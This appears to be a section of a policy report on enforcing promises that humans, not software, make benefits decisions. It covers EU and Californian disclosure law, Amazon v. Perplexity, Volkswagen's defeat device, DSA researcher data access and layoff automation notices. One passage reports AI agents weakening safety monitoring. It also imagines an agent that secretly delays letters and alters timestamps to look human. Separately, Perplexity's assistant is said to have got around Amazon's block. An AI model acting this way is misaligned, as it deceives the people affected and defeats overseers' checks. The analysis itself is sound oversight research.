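| California's bot law (2018) | Public prosecutors, or people who lost money, through the state's unfair competition law | Intent to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote | Very few reported cases |
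| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors, or a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information | Amazon noticed a shopping agent in its store |
| US Clean Air Act, on defeat devices | The federal government | A device weakens emission controls in normal driving, and no exemption applies | Researchers measured exhaust on the road |

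### AI disclosure laws

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that took effect that July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The one exception was that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks that AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

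The European Commission approved guidelines on Article 50 in July but put off their formal adoption until every translation was ready, according to its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

Under Article 50(1), a company that supplies an AI system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whatever the company's intent. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists four conditions for the duty, and two of them would probably exclude the benefits agency's refusals. The system must be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, not merely for sending automated responses, so a refusal letter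 does not qualify. The AI must also communicate with the person directly, not through a human intermediary. Even if the agency used a chatbot to discuss claims, it might avoid the duty by having a clerk pass on the chatbot's answers. This would give the agency a reason to add a nominal human, which is one of the disguises the draft forbids.

Another part of Article 50 requires labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but only if the organization publishes it without human review or editorial control. This doesn't cover a letter to one claimant, which is not a publication. The exception for reviewed text also leaves unclear what counts as review. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* describes the exception as narrow.

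The postponed high-risk rules would help more. From 2 December 2027, a public authority that uses AI to assess eligibility for benefits must tell claimants that it does, even if the AI only assists an official who signs the decision. But the notice would be the same whether the official had studied the file or approved the software's answer without reading it, so a claimant would still not know whether the official or the software had made the decision.

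Under a duty to disclose, a claimant whose letter carries no notice cannot tell whether a person dealt with her claim or the agency broke the rule. The draft clause bans disguise instead, so a letter could mislead her only by making a false statement, which she could try to check.

California's law, in force since July 2019, has the opposite weakness to Article 50(1) because it requires so much proof of intent. A prosecutor has to show that someone used a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication. The deception must also be intended to influence a sale or a vote, so the law would not cover a benefits refusal. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

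The California definition of a bot also has a loophole. It covers an online account if "all or substantially all" of its actions are not the result of a person. A company could hire someone to press "approve" before each message and argue that every action was the result of a person. The draft closes this loophole by counting an action as a person's only if the named person examined the case.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

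In the best-known dispute over software passing as a person, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can buy things for its user. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, but Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

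Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, gave the company's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity had been placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant operating in its store. Perplexity refused to identify the assistant, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

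These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the quick release of a new version is better evidence of deliberate evasion than the Chrome string, which other browsers also copy for ordinary reasons. The letter does not explain how Amazon spotted the assistant. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon later told the court it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human's. Both statements could be true if Amazon recognized some versions and not others.

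Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. Rijo explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool.

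In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant that, by Amazon's account, does not identify itself either.

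The appeals court did not decide whether copying Chrome's string was lawful. Amazon's complaint had alleged an intent to defraud, but liability under the hacking statute depends on who entered a computer, so the disguise at the center of the dispute hardly affected the result. A rule that forbids the disguise directly would avoid the need to rely on that statute. Amazon's terms of service include such a rule, and the court noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating its users through them. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and Perplexity could argue that its users had agreed to Amazon's terms and it had not. A delegation agreement would likewise bind the benefits agency but not the company that sold the agency its software, unless the agency passed the obligation on in its purchase contract.

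### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

A defeat device makes a vehicle's emission controls work less well on the road than in the official test. American rules define it mainly by its effect. A device qualifies if it weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless an exemption applies, for example because the device is needed to prevent engine damage. When manufacturers apply to sell a model, they must also list and justify every device that adjusts the controls, so an unlisted device is a problem for the company whatever its purpose.

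The Volkswagen case began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment attached to their exhausts. The council expected American diesel cars to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. The results came out in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

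Those measurements showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 to fix the supposed faults, but they had barely improved when California's regulator retested them the next spring. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. In August 2015 an employee defied his superiors' instructions and told a California official about the software, and the company formally admitted using it on 3 September.

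According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to work out whether a car was being tested. The steering wheel's position can indicate a test because nobody steers in a laboratory, even though the car's wheels are turning. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

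In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees had deleted thousands of documents after learning that the company was about to admit using the software. Volkswagen accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims by the government. It also agreed to a separate settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mainly to buy back cars and compensate owners. Two employees went to prison in the United States, with sentences of 40 months and seven years.

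The Volkswagen case supports the division in paragraph 4 of the draft, because the government could establish the civil violation from what the software did but needed evidence of people's knowledge and purpose to prove the crimes. It also shows why exemptions need limits. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated many European cars with software that fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and defended this as protection for the engine. In 2022 the European Court of Justice held that an exemption could not cover a device that would operate for most of the year in normal driving. For the same reason, a "security" exemption should not let a benefits agency withhold the authorship of most of its refusals.

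An auditor might copy the researchers' method by comparing how an agency behaves when it knows it is being tested and when it does not. Suppose reviewers reverse 4 percent of the software's recommendations during an announced audit and 0.1 percent in other weeks. The gap would be suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than in the Volkswagen case because people, unlike cars, work more carefully when someone is watching.

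### Innocent practices that look like masking

Comet's copied string doesn't necessarily show an intent to deceive. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on an internet engineering blog, points out that Chrome's string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. Websites often check the string and give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of the page, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string, and Brave often does something similar. A ban on misleading identifiers that ignored intent would catch companies that only want web pages to load properly.

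The post also defends disguise on principle, arguing that people are entitled to choose their browsing software and that a site able to demand honest identification could then exclude browsers that block advertisements. Amazon's conduct gives this some support, since the company asks agents to identify themselves partly so it can decide whether to admit them.

This argument does not apply to a benefits agency. A shopper who discloses that she is using an assistant may lose access to the store, but an agency that discloses its software loses only the appearance of having used people. Claimants cannot refuse to deal with the agency. They can only appeal, and the promise of a human decision was meant to make appealing worthwhile. The draft should therefore bind organizations that have promised to reserve decisions for people, but not individuals who use software to deal with those organizations,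 so a claimant could have an AI write her application without breaking the rule.

The agency can easily change most of its innocent practices to comply. A weekly mailing needs a second date on the letter, and a director's printed signature needs a line naming the official who made the decision. Compliance is harder for a small charity whose old software does not record who approved what. Paragraph 5 gives the charity 30 days, which may not be enough time to replace a computer system.

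### Motives that only the agency knows

Under an effect test, a complainant does not have to prove why the agency hid something, but she still has to prove facts that the agency holds, such as when its software reached a decision. Volkswagen likewise held facts that its regulators needed. The regulators overcame this advantage because outsiders could measure the exhaust without permission, and because the company needed regulatory approval to sell its next models.

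Outsiders can't test a benefits agency the way they can measure a car's emissions on the road, and the agency doesn't need a certificate to keep refusing claims. An agreement could create similar pressure by requiring yearly approval to use software in a category of cases. An agency that couldn't explain why its records disagreed with its letters would have to go back to handling those cases without the software. This would probably be more persuasive than a fine, which a public agency pays with taxpayers' money.

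Employees are the other source of evidence about motive. The Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions when he spoke to the regulator, and few people will do that without protection. Companies also learn to write less down, so a rule that punished only proven intent would mostly catch careless organizations.

### When an AI agent does the hiding

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Suppose the benefits agency tells an AI agent to send out decisions and keep complaints low. The agent finds that claimants complain less when refusals arrive after a week, so it begins to delay them. Nobody at the agency asked for the delay or knows about it, but it makes the letters look like the work of a human office. This raises the question of whose intent should count under the rule.

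The Ninth Circuit's ruling offers a partial answer. The court called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy quotes it in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). On that view, the agent has no intent for a court to examine, and whoever uses it, which here would be the agency, is responsible for what it does. But the judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left other kinds of liability open. They also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges for what their agents do.

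The supplier may share the blame. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a company could steer its users' agents so heavily that it becomes the legally responsible actor, though nobody knows where that line is. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that a supplier can change an agent's behavior remotely after the customer has installed it. A system that was honest when an agency installed it could therefore start delaying letters overnight.

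Under the draft, the delays breach paragraph 2(b) from the start, because the letters do not state when the agency reached the decisions. The penalty depends on what people at the agency knew, what they should have found out and how they reacted. American law on defeat-device parts has a comparable standard, which applies to a seller who "knows or should know" what a part is for. If only human intent counted, the delays would violate nothing, and agencies would benefit from not looking closely at what their agents were doing. But if the law treated everything an agent did as though a manager had ordered it, an agency that monitored its agents carefully would face the same penalty as one that ignored them.

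"Should have known" will need a definition. An agency that never compared its agent's decision times with its mailing dates would have little excuse for missing the delays, since the comparison takes a few minutes. It would have a better excuse if the agent had also altered the timestamps.

European guidance tries to prevent masking through the agent's design. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes that if a supplier cannot tell in advance whom an agent will meet, the draft guidelines would have the agent disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. This puts the duty on the people who build the agent, before it starts operating, but would not stop an agent from departing from its design.

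### Proving concealment without proving the breach

To prove that software made a reserved decision, a complainant may have to show how much thought an official gave to a file. Proving false authorship can be much simpler, because nobody has to settle how long a proper review takes. If an official's name appears on 200 refusals dated 14 May and the agency's leave records show that she was on vacation that week, she did not examine those cases that day. One such letter might be a clerical error, but 200 are hard to explain.

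Concealment can be harder to prove than the breach it hides. In the Volkswagen case, outsiders could measure the excess pollution in 2014, but the hidden software came to light only when people at the company described it. At the benefits agency, concealment is easier to prove because it leaves dates and names on paper, while the underlying breach happens in an official's mind.

But proof of masking does not establish that the agency delegated its decisions. An agency that claimed 120 reviewers and employed 40 might have been hiding budget cuts. So masking needs its own penalty, and a small one would not deter it. Suppose an agency that delegates openly has an 80 percent chance of paying a 10 million euro fine, for an expected cost of 8 million. If masking reduces that chance to 20 percent, the expected cost falls to 2 million, so masking saves the agency 6 million. If outsiders catch the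 masking itself 30 percent of the time, the fine for it must exceed 20 million to outweigh that saving.

If a complainant proves masking, an agreement could instead let a court presume that software made the decisions. The agency could rebut this presumption with evidence that its officials had worked on the files. The 40 overworked reviewers would probably have left notes, queries to claimants and corrected recommendations, and an agency with none of these would lose.

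## Outsiders' access to data on how an organization decides

A satellite can photograph a missile field without permission, but a benefits agency keeps its decision records on its own computers, where outsiders cannot see them. A promise not to interfere with observers would not give them access to those records. The agency would have to hand them over, much as START I required each side to supply recordings of its own missile tests.

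The nearest existing guarantee is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group, as a search engine, in August 2026. The act does not cover benefits agencies, but platforms also make huge numbers of decisions about people, many of them with software, and the act gives outsiders several ways to study how those decisions are made.

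### Two routes to a platform's data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act treats data that anyone can see on a platform differently from data that only the company holds. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as a feed of public posts, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles many of these cases because so many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

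Internal data are available only to "vetted" researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the later stages of a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision.
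2. If it approves, that regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
3. The company may ask the regulator to change the request, for example because it does not have the data or because access would expose trade secrets. The two sides may try mediation, and the company can also appeal.
4. The researcher and the company sign any necessary agreements. The researcher can lose access later by breaking the terms.

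The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025. They also cover data formats and documentation (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), since a table of unexplained codes would be nearly useless.

A team from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), written by two of the team's members, describes how the application was rejected. The team wanted to know whether paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had unfairly helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not supply reliably, and for internal material such as the company's moderation guidelines.

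The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of seven criteria. The researchers worked full time at universities but had not proved that they were eligible, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also said too little about data security, their independence from commercial interests, why they needed the data and what they would publish.

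Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had applied before the regulators published much guidance, and had treated the form like a grant application although it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They still think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and if they could not get through it, a small charity helping benefits claimants would probably struggle too.

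Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a further, circular problem for researchers without money, who need data to win grants but need funding to pursue the data.

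START I avoided this kind of delay because it required each party to hand over data after every missile test, without the other party having to apply for it. A delegation agreement could require the same automatic delivery for routine records and still require vetting for sensitive ones.

### The decision against X

The Commission enforces Article 40 against the largest platforms. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and impose further penalties for each day the company fails to comply with a decision. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, as AliExpress did.

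The European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay 120 million euros. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: a misleading "verified" badge, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and the failure to give researchers access to public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X's own procedure for requesting data was full of obstacles.

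X's terms of service had prohibited scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. The Commission therefore enforced something close to a non-interference clause as well as a duty to supply data. X could not block researchers from collecting public posts themselves while also making them request data through an application form that rarely worked.

The fine was lower than expected, and the Commission did not base it on the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). Enforcement was also slow. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and did not approve X's compliance plan until July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). A researcher who wanted to study an election in early 2024 would have waited more than two years for a plan, and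 the decision did not concern internal data.

### A public database with an entry for automation

Article 24(5) of the act requires platforms to send the Commission their content moderation decisions, with reasons, "without undue delay". The Commission publishes them in its Transparency Database, which researchers can use without applying for access. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024).

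*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes two entries on automation in each statement. One records whether software found the content, and the other records whether the decision was "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated". These entries are the closest existing parallel to a public register of who or what made an organization's decisions.

Platforms submitted more than 550 million statements to the database in its first two months, from 25 September to 25 November 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found widespread inconsistencies. X had more of them than any other platform.

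X indicated in its transparency reports that it automated some moderation, but it reported no automated decisions in the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries "fully automated", according to a later summary of the research in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

These mismatches do not prove that anyone lied. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have used a broader definition of full automation in its reports than in the database. If software removes a post and a moderator looks at it only when the user appeals, one employee might call the decision fully automated and another partially automated. X's entries are harder to explain this way, because X could also have chosen "partially automated". In both cases, outsiders noticed the mismatch only because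 the companies had to describe the same activity twice.

An agency could learn to give the same false answer in both places, so ideally somebody else would give the second answer. The act partly provides for this by requiring the largest platforms to publish assessments of the risks they create, along with reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents lengthy and often hard to understand, and describe a searchable library that Tech Policy Press built so that people could ask an AI assistant about them.

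Even accurate entries would not show how closely a person reviewed each case, because "partially automated" covers both a moderator who studies a post for ten minutes and one who approves the software's choice in two seconds. A register for the benefits agency would need to replace that category with facts, such as when the official opened and closed the file and whether she changed the recommended outcome.

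### The automation question in layoff notices

Companies that plan large layoffs in New York must file a notice with the state. In March 2025, the state's Department of Labor added a question to the form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers check a box to answer and, if they answer yes, name the technology.

About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Elsewhere, employers were much readier to mention AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, cites Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. By the firm's count, employers nationwide attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts.

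The two figures cover different places and periods, and the national one counts jobs, not companies. But zero is surprising. If automation had contributed to only one layoff in twenty, and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of the 160 companies would check the box would be about 1 in 3,700.

Employers have little reason to answer yes on the form. Investors may welcome an announcement that AI is cutting costs, but workers and legislators reading a layoff notice probably will not. Some companies may exaggerate AI's role in public to make ordinary cuts sound like progress, so the notices could be more accurate than their public statements. Readers cannot tell from the form which is more accurate, partly because employers have no clear definition of "contributed". Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without specific guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a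 checkbox".

Layoff notices also miss jobs that companies never fill. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told a Senate panel that the evidence on young workers in fields exposed to AI fits slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require more disclosure. Companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would report each year how many workers AI had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. They would also have to describe any human oversight of their AI. The governor had not signed the bill by late August, when its sponsors held an event urging her to sign it. In *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B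 (Bronson)*, the Business Council of New York State opposes the reporting requirement as too "intensive".

The bill would be a weak means of verification. The state would publish only aggregate figures, so readers could not check one company's answers against other information about it. The fine for failing to report is at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily afford. The bill also gives a company 90 days to fix a violation and sets no separate penalty for a false report.

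Other states are adding questions too. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged.

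Two federal bills would extend the idea to the whole country. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish a report on them. House members introduced a version of the bill in June 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but would only encourage them to share data on how they use AI. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

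Palagashvili suggested that employers, who already report wages to the government, also report each worker's occupation. This would rely less on an employer's explanation. For a delegation agreement, such records might show that an agency had gone from 120 claims officers to 40 while its refusals stayed the same.

### Companies that obstructed researchers

Outsiders who cannot get data from an organization may collect it from the people it deals with. Researchers at New York University did this with a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers installed it to copy the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. The researchers used the data to find political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label.

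Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's own tools for studying advertisements. The company said it was protecting users' privacy in line with a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

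Facebook had some reason to be careful, since a researcher's app had harvested data from millions of its users in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But the volunteers had chosen to share what they saw, and the people who had not consented were mainly advertisers, whose messages were meant for the public. Benefits claimants who pooled their refusal letters would be in much the same position as the volunteers. The agency could object that the letters named its officials, but the claimants could easily black out the names.

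In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the center had scraped posts in breach of its terms and had used someone else's login to reach data held by an analytics company. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the center for its speech, and X appealed. Even though the case was dismissed, a small research group might avoid a subject if publishing meant eight months in court.

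American law gives scrapers only partial protection. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying web pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a lower court later found that the company in that case, hiQ, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In November 2024 X introduced terms that charge users $15,000 for every million posts they view or copy beyond a daily limit of a million.

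A company can also shut down its tools. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to follow popular posts. Neither company had promised to keep its tool running, so researchers had no more claim to continued access than journalists had to satellite images that a supplier withheld.

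A delegation agreement would therefore need to protect observers as well as require the organization to supply data. It could bar the organization from suing, disconnecting or penalizing people who collect public information or share their own letters, and void any contract term that conflicts with this. The organization could still act against someone who broke into its computers or published a claimant's medical records.

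### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

An observer checking whether people made the decisions in benefits cases needs to know when the software produced a recommendation, when an official opened and closed the file, whether the official changed the outcome and which official it was. A code can replace the official's name, as long as it always refers to the same person. The observer needs almost none of the personal information the file may contain, such as a diagnosis, a bank statement or an account of a divorce.

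Removing names may not be enough to protect applicants' privacy. In a village where one person applied for a disability benefit in March, a table of March refusals by village and type of benefit could reveal that the agency turned her down. Statisticians usually deal with this by merging small groups. Officials need privacy too, since a manager could use records of how long each file took to punish the most careful reviewers for being slow.

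Publishing only totals reduces both dangers but can hide what an agreement is meant to detect. Suppose officials spend an average of six minutes on each of 10,000 refusals. They might have spent about six minutes on every one, or they might have approved 9,000 in ten seconds each and spent 58.5 minutes on each of the other 1,000. An agency should therefore publish the spread of review times, such as the share under one minute, as well as the average.

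Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold how a model works than to withhold who used it. A supplier might lose money if a competitor learned how its software weighs evidence of fraud, but it is hard to see how the supplier would be harmed if the public learned that officials reversed 2 percent of the software's recommendations.

European law already has a way of handling such claims. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a mobile phone company's refusal to give an Austrian customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used personal data. If the company believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in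 secrecy.

Applicants and agencies can both game the system. Applicants who knew exactly what the fraud software looked for could adjust their claims, so the agency has good reason to keep those rules from the public. A dishonest applicant could learn very little from review times, but an agency can inflate them by having staff leave unread files open. Observers could respond by varying what they measure without announcing it in advance, though this would make the monitoring rules less predictable for honest agencies.

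The organization can also change its system while researchers are studying it. In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics to study its platforms and the American election. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites that project as a case where undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias the results. Even with full access to the study's data, a researcher could mistake the effect of a temporary setting for the platform's normal behavior. An agency should have to supply its decision records together with a dated log of changes to its software.

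Different people could receive different records. The following division is only an illustration.

| Records | Who could see them | When |
|---|---|---|
| When the software and the official each acted on a claim, with the official's code | The claimant | With the refusal letter |
| Number of refusals, staff hours and spread of review times | Everyone | Monthly |
| Individual decision records without names, and the log of software changes | Vetted researchers, on a secure system | After three months |
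| Full files and the software itself | A regulator or court | On demand |

A three-month delay in releasing data would protect current fraud investigations and do little harm to a study of long-term patterns. But a claimant in Britain normally has one month to ask the department to reconsider a decision, so the data would arrive too late to help her. Her own record therefore has to come with the decision letter.

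Access to their own records can help people challenge an organization's decisions. Several drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands to obtain data about how it had dismissed them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in some of those dismissals was little more than symbolic. If the drivers had received their records automatically, they could have compared them before hiring a lawyer.

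Vetting is the weak point in the table. Experience with Article 40 suggests that deciding who qualifies can take months, even for established academics, and an agency with any say in the choice could favor sympathetic researchers. The public monthly figures are therefore the most important row, because a journalist could use them without anyone's approval to decide whether to investigate further.

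### A watched organization that watches nobody

Unlike Washington and Moscow, a benefits claimant cannot retaliate in kind. If the agency stops sending its records, she cannot withhold hers, because she would then get no benefit.

Instead of retaliation, the DSA relies on fines, which depend on a regulator's willingness to impose them. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the act themselves. A regulator may hesitate when the company is powerful or has a powerful government behind it. Bloomberg reported that even the modest fine against X was likely to raise tensions with the White House. Later that month the State Department retaliated against the observers by barring five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a former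 EU commissioner who had championed the act.

Public agencies depend on legislatures for money, so a legislature could withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency delivered its records. This would resemble reciprocity, since each side would have something the other needed. But a legislature that wanted cheap, fast decisions might not want to know how the agency was making them. Claimants would also be the first to suffer if the money ran short.

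The penalty could also apply to each decision. A refusal could take effect only when the claimant receives a record of who or what made it, and when. If the record did not arrive within, say, 14 days, the agency would have to pay the claim provisionally until it decided again. The claimant would not have to wait for a regulator to investigate, much as neither superpower needed a court's permission to respond to jamming.

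Such a rule could be expensive, because a computer failure might oblige the agency to pay thousands of people who did not qualify. The agency would struggle to recover money they had already spent on rent. To limit the expense, the agreement could cap the provisional payments and allow a short extension for any failure the agency reported at once. It could hardly force a private company to lend money in the meantime to someone it had refused, so the penalty for companies might have to be a fixed payment to the customer.

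Because an agency would lose money whenever a record was missing, the rule would also give it a strong reason to produce one for every refusal, including those that no official examined. The claimant could tell at once whether a record had arrived, but to find out whether it was true, she would still need the payroll figures, other people's letters or a reviewer willing to talk.
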